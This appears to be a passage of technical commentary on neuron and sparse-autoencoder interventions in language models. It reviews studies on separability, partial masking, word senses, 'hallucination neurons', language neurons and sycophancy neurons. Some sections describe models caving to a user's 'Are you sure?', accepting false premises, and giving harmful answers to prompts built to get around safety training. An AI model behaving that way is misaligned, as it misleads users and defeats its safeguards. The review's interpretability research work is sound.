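If the k concepts are equally common, JSD is the number of bits of information that the activation provides about which concept a text belongs to. Identifying the concept with certainty takes log₂ k bits. D is therefore 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A layer's score is the average of D over its neurons.

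The ordinary neurons of Gemma-2-2B scored between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets, while the features of an SAE with about 65,000 features scored between 0.45 and 0.71. The square root makes low scores look better than they are. On AG News, which has four classes, ordinary neurons scored 0.366. A neuron with that score provides 0.27 of the 2 bits needed to identify the class, while an SAE feature with the average score of 0.709 provides 1 bit.

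Two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart would score 0.40. If the ordinary neurons are roughly like this, the range within 2.5σ of one concept's mean includes more than 90% of another concept's activations.

Part of the SAE's advantage may come from how D is defined. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 for any neuron whose activations all belong to a single concept. This rule can hardly apply to residual stream coordinates, which are active on every text. SAE features are inactive on most texts, so they may qualify more often.

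### Attenuation by posterior probability

Range masking treats every activation inside the range alike, including those that more often come from another concept. Fereidouni and colleagues propose *attenuation via posterior probabilities*, which reduces an activation x in proportion to the probability that it belongs to the target concept. If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, this probability is

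π(x) = f_target(x) / (f₁(x) + … + f_k(x))

The new activation is (1 − π(x))·x if x lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean, and x otherwise.

Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 2 on texts about dice and 5 on texts about poetry, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. To suppress dice, the two methods change the activation as follows:

| Activation | Probability of dice | After range masking | After attenuation |
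|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.9% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 0 | 0.55 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 0 | 3.27 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 5 | 5 |

An activation of 4 is fairly typical of poetry. Range masking removes it, while attenuation preserves most of it. The drawback of attenuation is that it also preserves most of an activation of 4 on a text about dice, where that value is unusually high.

The method also assumes equal prior probabilities. If only 1% of texts were about dice and the rest about poetry, an activation of 2 would be slightly more likely to come from poetry (52%) than from dice, but the method would still remove almost all of it. Assuming equal priors may be harmless in a test with equally common classes, but it will cause more mistakes in ordinary text, where some concepts are rare.

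### Ordinary neurons and SAE features

Fereidouni and colleagues compared attenuation with full masking and three other partial methods in Gemma-2-2B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They changed the residual stream after the last layer, at the token where the model predicts the label. Only the conversion to scores comes after this point, so no later layer can compensate for the change or amplify it.

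The SAE for Gemma is the one with about 65,000 features, of which 93 are active on a typical input. Gemma's accuracy losses in percentage points were as follows, again with the target first and the other concepts second.

| Dataset | Neurons, attenuated | Neurons, fully masked | SAE features, attenuated | SAE features, fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.6 / 5.1 | 71.0 / 59.4 | 58.1 / 27.8 | 67.6 / 67.6 |
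| AG News | 35.6 / 0.8 | 28.4 / 18.7 | 62.4 / 2.2 | 67.4 / 7.1 |
| Emotions | 6.6 / 1.5 | 12.6 / 8.7 | 26.8 / 3.6 | 41.5 / 29.5 |
| DBpedia | 12.6 / 1.3 | 36.4 / 19.4 | 41.1 / 1.2 | 41.3 / 13.8 |
| Named entities | 9.2 / 1.2 | 25.9 / 12.5 | 54.1 / 3.3 | 55.3 / 17.1 |

For ordinary neurons, attenuation spares the other concepts partly because it has little effect on the target. On DBpedia, the target loses 12.6 points under attenuation and 36.4 under full masking. Fereidouni and colleagues rank methods by the target's loss minus the average loss of the other concepts. By this measure, full masking is better on both DBpedia (17 points against 11) and named entities (13 against 8). A fairer comparison would adjust the strength of each method until the target lost the same amount under both.

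The SAE results come close to such a comparison. On DBpedia and named entities, attenuation and full masking reduce the target's accuracy by nearly the same amount, but attenuation reduces accuracy on the other concepts by only 1.2 and 3.3 points, compared with 13.8 and 17.1 for full masking. This is good evidence that the strength of an SAE feature carries information that full masking doesn't use. It also suggests that many of the features still respond to several of these concepts. Full masking reduces accuracy for every part of speech by the same 67.6 points, so it has no selective effect there.

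Accuracy can hide damage to the other concepts, because a model can still rank the correct label first while giving it far less probability. When researchers fully masked SAE features on AG News, the other classes lost only 7.1 points of accuracy, but the average probability of the correct label fell by 0.428 for these classes and by 0.434 for the target. With attenuation, that probability fell by 0.412 for the target and rose by 0.031 for the other classes.

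The results from the second model are less favorable to SAEs. Attenuating ordinary neurons raised perplexity by at most 0.27 on any dataset, while attenuating SAE features raised it by between 1.3 and 7.1. On the Emotions dataset, the SAE features were also slightly less selective. In Gemma, by contrast, attenuation raised perplexity by less than 0.6 for ordinary neurons and less than 0.35 for this SAE's features.

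Across both models, higher separability was associated with more selective suppression. The correlation was 0.77 for the average of the four partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. Fereidouni and colleagues infer that partial methods make better use of separability, but with a few dozen data points, the difference between the two correlations could well be due to chance.

Much of the correlation may also come from the difference between neurons and SAE features, since the features generally score higher on both measures. Among Gemma's ordinary neurons, DBpedia has the highest separability of the five datasets but ranks third in selectivity under attenuation.

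### When one activation cannot distinguish two functions

If two concepts produce the same distribution of activations in a neuron, no rule based on that neuron's activation can suppress one and spare the other. Range masking zeroes both equally often. Attenuation assigns each concept a probability of one half at every activation, so it halves the neuron's contribution to both. With 14 indistinguishable concepts, it would leave 93% of the neuron's contribution to each, including the target.

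Haider and colleagues plot two coordinates of GPT-2 that are among the most active for all four classes of AG News. The classes' activation distributions are partly separate for coordinate 480 but overlap completely for coordinate 675.

Partial overlap is common, despite the emphasis in the paper's main text on how limited it is. The overlap exceeded 75% in 42% of the combinations of neuron and concept pair for Llama on the Emotions dataset, but in only 9% for GPT-2 on DBpedia. The ranges helped least for Llama on Emotions, where they reduced the other classes' loss from 69.6 to 59.4 points, and most for GPT-2 on DBpedia, where they reduced it from 15.4 to 1.5.

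How well the other classes are spared also depends on the layer. In GPT-2, the distributions for different classes overlap heavily in the early layers and begin to separate around layers 5 and 6. When Haider and colleagues intervened in the second or third layer, accuracy on the other classes fell by more than 50 points. Separation near the output may partly reflect the task, because by then the model has to represent the label it will output.

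Even well-separated ranges don't isolate one concept when an input contains both. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, neuron A has the value ½d + ½p when the input contains dice with strength d and poetry with strength p. A value of 1 could mean dice with strength 2, poetry with strength 2, or both with strength 1. Removing only the dice also requires the value of neuron B, which distinguishes dice from poetry.

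*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes this as the difference between alternating interference, where two features share a direction but occur on different inputs, and simultaneous interference, where they occur together. If two independent features each occur in 1% of texts, about 2% of texts contain exactly one of them and 0.01% contain both. Toy models work despite a great deal of alternating interference, but they seem not to superpose features that often occur together.

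This is encouraging for selective suppression, because features that share a neuron will then rarely be active at the same time. But they may still produce similar activation levels. Later layers can use other neurons to determine which feature is present, so there is no obvious reason why training would keep the levels apart in every neuron.

### Choosing neurons that distinguish two senses

If a neuron doesn't distinguish two functions, researchers can leave it unchanged and look for neurons that do. Ait Hou and Hwa try this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* with the two senses of words such as "bank". For each neuron in a feed-forward block, they calculate the difference between its average activations for the two senses, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They call a neuron sense-selective if the result is above 2 and sense-blind if it is below 0.5.

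By the table at the start of this section, a range around one sense would catch about 98% of the other sense's activations at a difference of 0.5, and still 69% at a difference of 2. Ait Hou and Hwa don't use ranges. They replace each chosen neuron's activation with its average, in all layers of GPT-2 but only at the position of the ambiguous word. With 53 words and 142 neurons in each group, perplexity changed as follows:

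| | Neurons selective for sense A | Neurons selective for sense B | Sense-blind neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Sentences with sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes. Ait Hou and Hwa report that sense-selective ablation is 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ablation. This figure matches the average of the two sense-selective values (0.66 and 2.52) divided by the sense-blind value (0.24). For sense A alone, the ratio is only about 2.8.

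The result for sense A looks even weaker when compared with the random group. Ablating random neurons changed perplexity on sentences with sense A by −0.64, a larger change than the +0.55 from ablating the neurons selected for that sense. The effect on sense B is more convincing because it is much larger than any effect in the random group.

Other tests gave similar results. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered GPT-2's accuracy at choosing words that fit the intended sense by 8 percentage points, from 73%, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point. For the word "match", ablating selective neurons in layer 6 was 5.5 times as specific as ablating blind ones, and for "light" it was 12 times as specific.

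Ablating sense-selective neurons may have a smaller effect, relative to ablating comparison groups, in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, it changed the distribution of predicted tokens 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the comparison groups did, but at 12 to 13 billion parameters the ratio was 1.2 to 2.1. These ratios measure the size of the effect, not its specificity, so they don't show whether word senses are harder to separate in the larger models.

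Ablating the selective neurons can weaken one sense, but it doesn't change whatever the shared neurons contribute to that sense. It therefore doesn't remove one function from a polysemantic neuron.

### Making the features nearly orthogonal

A more radical option is to change the model so that its features interfere less. If two feature directions dⱼ and d_k have length 1, moving the residual stream by δ along dⱼ changes the readout of feature k by δ·(dⱼ · d_k). The change is zero if the directions are at right angles. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, therefore train an SAE with a penalty on overlaps:

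‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ · (sum of (dⱼ · d_k)² over all pairs of features)

They also prove an upper bound on how far the model's output can differ from its output under an ideal intervention that changes only one feature. The bound falls as the average squared overlap falls, but in their numerical example it was far above the actual difference.

The penalty can't remove all interference when there are more features than dimensions. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 features in a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions. They cite a theorem of Welch, which implies that a feature's squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least 27.4 on average. The sum would be about 28.4 for random directions, so the penalty can reduce overlap only slightly below the random level.

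Each overlap can still be small (about 0.02), and the SAE keeps only the 20 strongest features on each token, so most of this interference never reaches the output. If training doesn't fix the lengths of the directions, it can also reduce the penalty by shortening them without changing the angles.

Miller and colleagues inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so that later layers received only its reconstruction. They then kept the decoder fixed and trained the rest of the model to work with it on mathematical problems. To test interventions, they found 12 features for male first names and wrote 30 word problems, each with a version for every name. Whenever a name's feature was active, they set it to zero and activated another name's feature, which gave 3,960 combinations.

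With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The penalty made no significant difference to mathematical accuracy, and it didn't matter for removing the old name, which almost always disappeared in every version of the model at this strength. In this experiment, orthogonality mainly helped with adding a concept and wasn't needed to suppress one.

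A new name that appears more often is evidence of a more effective intervention, but not necessarily of a more isolated one. Miller and colleagues also measured how much of the original answer survived, and how much the distribution of active SAE features changed:

| Penalty λ | Share of the original tokens kept in order | Change in the features used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
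| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty gives slightly less spill-over than no penalty, but the two milder penalties give more. If orthogonality steadily reduced interference, the middle rows would lie between the others. Still, the strictest penalty also reduced the change in features when the researchers swapped places and animals instead of names, so the small improvement is probably real.

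The test is also fairly easy, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because the answer to a problem about Mike's letters doesn't depend on his name. Replacing a feature that the calculation uses, such as a unit of measurement, would be a harder test of whether the other features stay intact.

Orthogonal features can still share neurons, as in the earlier example of two features rotated by 45°. Scaling only one of those neurons still changes the readouts of both features. Moving the stream along one feature's direction doesn't change the other's readout, but it requires changing both neurons together.

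## Scaling neurons that were chosen for a behaviour

Many studies pick a behaviour, such as giving false answers or writing in Thai, and scale the neurons most closely associated with it, instead of choosing neurons by their connected features or input clusters. Their evidence about polysemanticity comes mostly from side effects. For example, if amplifying neurons chosen for arithmetic also changes how a model writes poetry, some of those neurons may be involved in both.

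An early example is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai and colleagues, 2022), which looked for the neurons behind individual facts. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) describes them as neurons whose suppression prevents a model from expressing a particular fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu and colleagues, 2024) challenged this interpretation. According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), the doubt is whether the interventions locate knowledge or work through more diffuse mechanisms. For example, if suppressing a neuron stops a model from naming Paris as the capital of France, the neuron might store that fact, or it might just make city names more likely.

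### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao and colleagues looked for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o marked the tokens that stated the answer. They then calculated each neuron's average share of its layer's output, separately for the answer tokens and the other tokens.

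A linear classifier learned to recognise the answer tokens of false answers from these shares. It gives each neuron a weight, and a penalty on the size of the weights drives most of them to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. (The formula for the labels marks true answers as the positive class, which contradicts the text and is presumably a slip.)

Between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand neurons are H-Neurons, depending on the model. Gemma 3 4B has about 35 among its 348,160 neurons, and Llama 3.1 8B has about nine among its 458,752. On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

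Gao and colleagues scaled all of a model's H-Neurons together, by factors from 0 to 3, and measured how often the model did the following:

- answered a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- adopted false information from a text in the prompt
- replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- gave harmful information in response to a prompt designed to get around its safety training

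All four generally became more common as s increased. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of s, increasing s from 0 to 3 raises the rates by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a general tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, the neurons aren't polysemantic even though they affect four different tests, because all four measure the same tendency.

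Some of these results could also come from a loss of ability, because a model that has become worse at answering questions will more often replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a comparison for the classifiers but report no such comparison for the scaling, so we can't tell how much of the increase a similar disturbance to other neurons would cause.

They also report no test of general abilities. When selecting the H-Neurons, they chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with those neurons suppressed. This makes a large loss of trivia ability less likely, but it doesn't test arithmetic or translation.

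The test with false information arguably measures a useful ability, because its compliance rate is the model's accuracy at answering from the text it was given. If suppression lowers this rate, the model may have become more sceptical or worse at using documents. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simple suppression or amplification isn't enough to reduce hallucinations while keeping the model helpful.

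### Two retests

Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection with Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They got smaller groups, of nine and seven neurons for the two tests below. They then measured the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions, with five random seeds:

| Model and questions | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
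| MedGemma, biomedical | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy in both models, whereas it should have raised accuracy if the neurons caused false answers. Cavus and colleagues emphasise that the decreases are statistically significant and that suppressing random neurons from the same layers doesn't reproduce them. But they tested significance against the unaltered model, not against the model with random neurons suppressed. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point loss from suppressing the selected neurons.

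Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy in both models. Splitting the changes as we did for the clusters of continuations gives a common part of −1.5 points for Gemma and −1.4 for MedGemma. The reversing part is +0.9 points for Gemma and −0.5 for MedGemma, so with more activation this part raises accuracy in Gemma but lowers it in MedGemma.

Vaddi and Vaddi found that scaling H-Neurons had almost no effect on the rate of false answers. They scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 new questions in each of six domains. Suppression raised the rate of false answers by 0.19 percentage points, or about seven answers out of 3,600, and tripling the activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Neither change was significant. The models always gave their most likely answer, so the scaling may have shifted probabilities without changing which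 answer was most likely. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-Neurons indicate hallucination but that scaling them does not control it. They point out that Gao and colleagues measured compliance rather than accuracy, so both results may be right.

The way the classifier selects neurons helps explain why a neuron can predict a behaviour well even if scaling it has little effect on that behaviour. When two neurons are strongly correlated, either is enough for the prediction, and the penalty makes the classifier drop one of them almost arbitrarily. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons for Gemma across three sets of questions, and no neuron was selected for all three. Of the 22, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with at least one neuron outside the selection. Suppressing a selected neuron leaves these correlated neurons in place.

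Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether classifiers trained on one domain worked in others. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a classifier trained to detect mistakes about vulnerable code had an AUC of 0.210 on moral questions, so the neurons that predicted errors in code predicted correct answers about morality. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons may be polysemantic, with a different role in each domain.

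A simpler explanation is that the classifier detects which answer the model gives. Both tasks are yes-or-no judgments. If the model's mistakes are mostly "yes" on code and mostly "no" on morality, a neuron that is active for "yes" would predict errors on code and correct answers on morality without having two functions. The code classifier was also barely better than chance on code itself, with an AUC of 0.563.

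### Language-specific neurons

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, study neurons that are active mainly in one or a few of 18 languages. For each neuron, they measure the proportion of tokens in each language on which its activation is positive, then rescale these proportions to add up to 1. Calling the results p₁ to p₁₈, the neuron's score is the entropy

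−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₈ log p₁₈)

The score is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and log 18, or about 2.9, if it is equally active in all of them. The selected neurons are those with the lowest 1% of scores, after excluding neurons that are not often active in any language. The score measures specificity only among languages, so a neuron that is active on both Thai and computer code could count as a Thai neuron if the other texts contain no code.

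Their "activation" is the output of the function σ. In the gated blocks of these models, this output is one of two factors in a neuron's activation as defined earlier, so setting it to a fixed value doesn't fully determine the neuron's contribution.

Rahmanisa and colleagues use "factors" that are mostly replacement values, not multipliers. For two factors, they average the neuron's activation over each sentence in the target language and take the highest or the median of these averages. For two others, they take the neuron's highest activation in the current sentence and either replace the activation with it or add it to the activation. To deactivate a neuron, they set its activation to zero or to its 10th percentile.

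They gave the models unfinished factual sentences and compared two versions of the answer, one in the language of the sentence and one in the target language. The score is the percentage of sentences for which the target version gained probability relative to the other. These are the averages for Indonesian sentences and 14 target languages:

| New activation | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B |
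|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average in the target language | 95.7 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| Median average in the target language | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| Highest in the current sentence | 69.7 | 84.9 | 68.9 |
| Original plus highest in the current sentence | 67.6 | 83.5 | 65.8 |
| Zero | 43.7 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| 10th percentile | 19.3 | 14.6 | 10.4 |

(The paper's averages are lower because it divides the sum for 14 languages by 15.) A score of 100 means that the probabilities always moved toward the target language, but even a tiny shift counts, so the model may not have switched to that language.

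Values from the target language work best because they don't depend on whether the neuron is already active. Tamil neurons are probably almost inactive in an Indonesian sentence, so even their highest activation there is low. Using that activation gave a score of 1.1 for Tamil in Qwen, compared with 100 for values from Tamil text.

Setting neurons to zero gave inconsistent results. For English neurons, the scores were 84 to 100, as if deactivating them made English more likely. One possible reason is that the activation function σ is slightly negative for most negative inputs in these models. If an English neuron has a small negative value in an Indonesian sentence, setting it to zero raises it. The 10th percentile is probably negative, which would explain why setting neurons to that value more reliably moves probabilities away from the target language.

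Rahmanisa and colleagues then measured the effect on other tasks in six models, using the highest value from the target language. When the neurons matched the language of the task, average accuracy changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points. When they belonged to another language, accuracy fell by 3.4 to 7.2 points on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and by 1.4 to 6.0 points on XCOPA, which tests whether it can identify causes and effects. On a test of factual knowledge, accuracy changed by −1.0 to +0.5 points.

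This is a clear side effect, but it isn't good evidence that the neurons have a second function. Pushing a model toward Thai while it is reasoning about a French sentence could disrupt the reasoning even if that is all the Thai neurons do. Setting them to a high Thai value also changes their activations more on French text, where they are usually inactive, than on Thai text, where they are already active. A matched control on the French text would account for this difference.

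### Arithmetic neurons and poetry

*Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora, 2026) shows a side effect on an apparently unrelated task. Akhtar and colleagues run GPT-2 Medium on texts from one task, such as arithmetic, and on neutral descriptive sentences. In each layer, they choose the neurons whose average activation is highest on the task relative to the neutral sentences. They say they hook the "feed-forward output", so the chosen neurons may be coordinates of the vector that the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream rather than hidden units.

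Akhtar and colleagues describe scale factors of 1.5 to 3, but their main experiment uses 12 factors from 1.1 to 2.4, combined with 24 layers and groups of 3 to 25 neurons. They measure the relative change in the probability of the correct token on 12 tasks in arithmetic, poetry, code and logic. This probability rose by 27.85% on average where it started below 7%, but rarely by more than 7% where it started above 10%. They conclude that amplification helps when the relevant neurons are too weakly active and does little once they are "saturated".

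Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the same increase in a token's score raises a low probability by a larger percentage than a high one. Adding 0.5 to the score of the correct token raises a probability of 1% by 64%, but a probability of 50% by only 24%. This can't explain everything. An intervention that raises a probability of 1% by 28% should raise one of 40% by about 15%, but the average gain on code was only 3.2%, from starting probabilities of 32% to 51%. The gains on hard tasks are also small in absolute terms, since even a 70% increase takes a probability of 1% to only 1.7%.

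Akhtar and colleagues tested for interference by scaling 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 and measuring the model's poetry, whose "fluency" fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Scaling poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. They attribute the difference to the order of the layers, since a change in layer 8 affects everything after it, while the arithmetic is finished before layer 21. But a change in layer 21 can still alter the final answer, so the order alone doesn't explain the difference.

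The loss of fluency might mean that the arithmetic neurons also have a function in poetry, but there are other explanations. Multiplying any 15 active neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 might make poetry worse, and the interference test has no random group to rule this out. Fluency also isn't among the four measures that Akhtar and colleagues define. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the same intervention in layer 8 has almost no effect on poetry or code, which they take as evidence that the neurons are specific to arithmetic. Perhaps they got that result with smaller scaling factors.

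### Ten neurons and the word "No"

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They use pairs of prompts, one with a false premise and one with a true premise. For a neuron with output weights v, they calculate

importance = (v · d) × (change in activation between the two prompts)

where d is the vector the model uses to score "No", minus the one it uses to score "Yes". A neuron ranks highly if its activation depends on the premise and its output weights directly affect the choice between "No" and "Yes".

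Doubling the activations of the top ten neurons made the models correct false premises more often:

| Model and prompts | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompts used for selection | 9 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Qwen3-4B, held-out prompts | 22 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 98 of 200 | 126 of 200 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, TruthfulQA | 103 of 200 | 176 of 200 |

The gain in Qwen3-4B fell from 28 percentage points on the held-out prompts to 14 on TruthfulQA, a separate collection of common misconceptions. Scaling the neurons by a factor of 5 made the model's text less coherent.

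All of these prompts contain false premises, so a model that said "No" more often would also score better, but it would wrongly reject true statements. Liu and colleagues would need to double the same neurons on prompts with true premises to rule this out.

Ablating ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B reduced how often it corrected the user on TruthfulQA from 51.5% to zero. In another test, the model first answered a question correctly, and the user then asked "Are you sure?" and suggested a wrong answer. The unaltered model accepted the wrong answer on 11 of 30 questions. With 20 neurons ablated, it never did. Suppression therefore made the model worse at correcting the user but better at keeping its own correct answers.

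Liu and colleagues propose that the neurons have a single function, second-guessing a claim, which helps when the claim is the user's false premise and hurts when it is the model's own correct answer. Someone who treated these as two behaviours might call the neurons polysemantic. But the neurons may just make "No" more likely than "Yes" at the start of a reply, which is what Liu and colleagues selected them for. In the examples they give, the ablated model begins its reply with "Yes" in both tests, which means agreeing with the user after a false premise and keeping its answer after "Are you sure?" When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the ablated model said yes but went on to name Paris, so it still had the right answer.

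### Groups and unmeasured functions

The studies differ most in their controls. None of them includes both a broad test of other abilities and random neurons that change the stream by a similar amount:

| Study | Selection | Models | New activation | Target effect | Side effects | Controls for scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Classifier for false answers | Six, 4B to 70B | 0 to 3 times | Compliance generally rises with s | General abilities not reported | None reported |
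| Cavus and colleagues | Same, with stricter labels | Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B | 0 and 2 times | Accuracy falls by 0.6 to 2.4 points | Not tested | Random neurons, same layers |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Same, for each domain | Three, 3B to 8B | 0 to 3 times | No significant change | No significant change in other domains | Random neurons |
| Rahmanisa and colleagues | Active in few languages | Six, 0.5B to 9B | Fixed or taken from the text | Probabilities move toward the target language | Worse reasoning in other languages | Less specific neurons |
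| Akhtar and colleagues | More active on the task than on neutral text | GPT-2 Medium | 1.1 to 2.5 times | Unlikely correct tokens gain 28% on average | Poetry falls by 8 to 12 points | Poetry neurons tested on arithmetic |
| Liu and colleagues | Effect on "No" versus "Yes" | Qwen3-4B | 2 and 5 times | 22 to 36 corrections out of 50 | Less coherent text at 5 times | None reported for amplification |

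These experiments mostly scale neurons in groups, so an effect on two behaviours doesn't show that any single neuron is polysemantic. Some neurons in a group may also have no effect. Liu and colleagues ablated ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, adding one at a time to the ablated set, and the number of corrections on 16 prompts fell from 14 to 4. The number changed only when they added the first, second and fifth neurons. But testing each neuron alone can miss combined effects. Ablating the first neuron alone flipped one prompt and ablating the second alone flipped two, but ablating both together flipped five.

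A neuron chosen for one behaviour may also have functions that nobody measured. Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in 70B models that disable the whole model when masked. A researcher who tested the masked model only on trivia, or only on translation, would wrongly conclude that the neurons were specific to that task.
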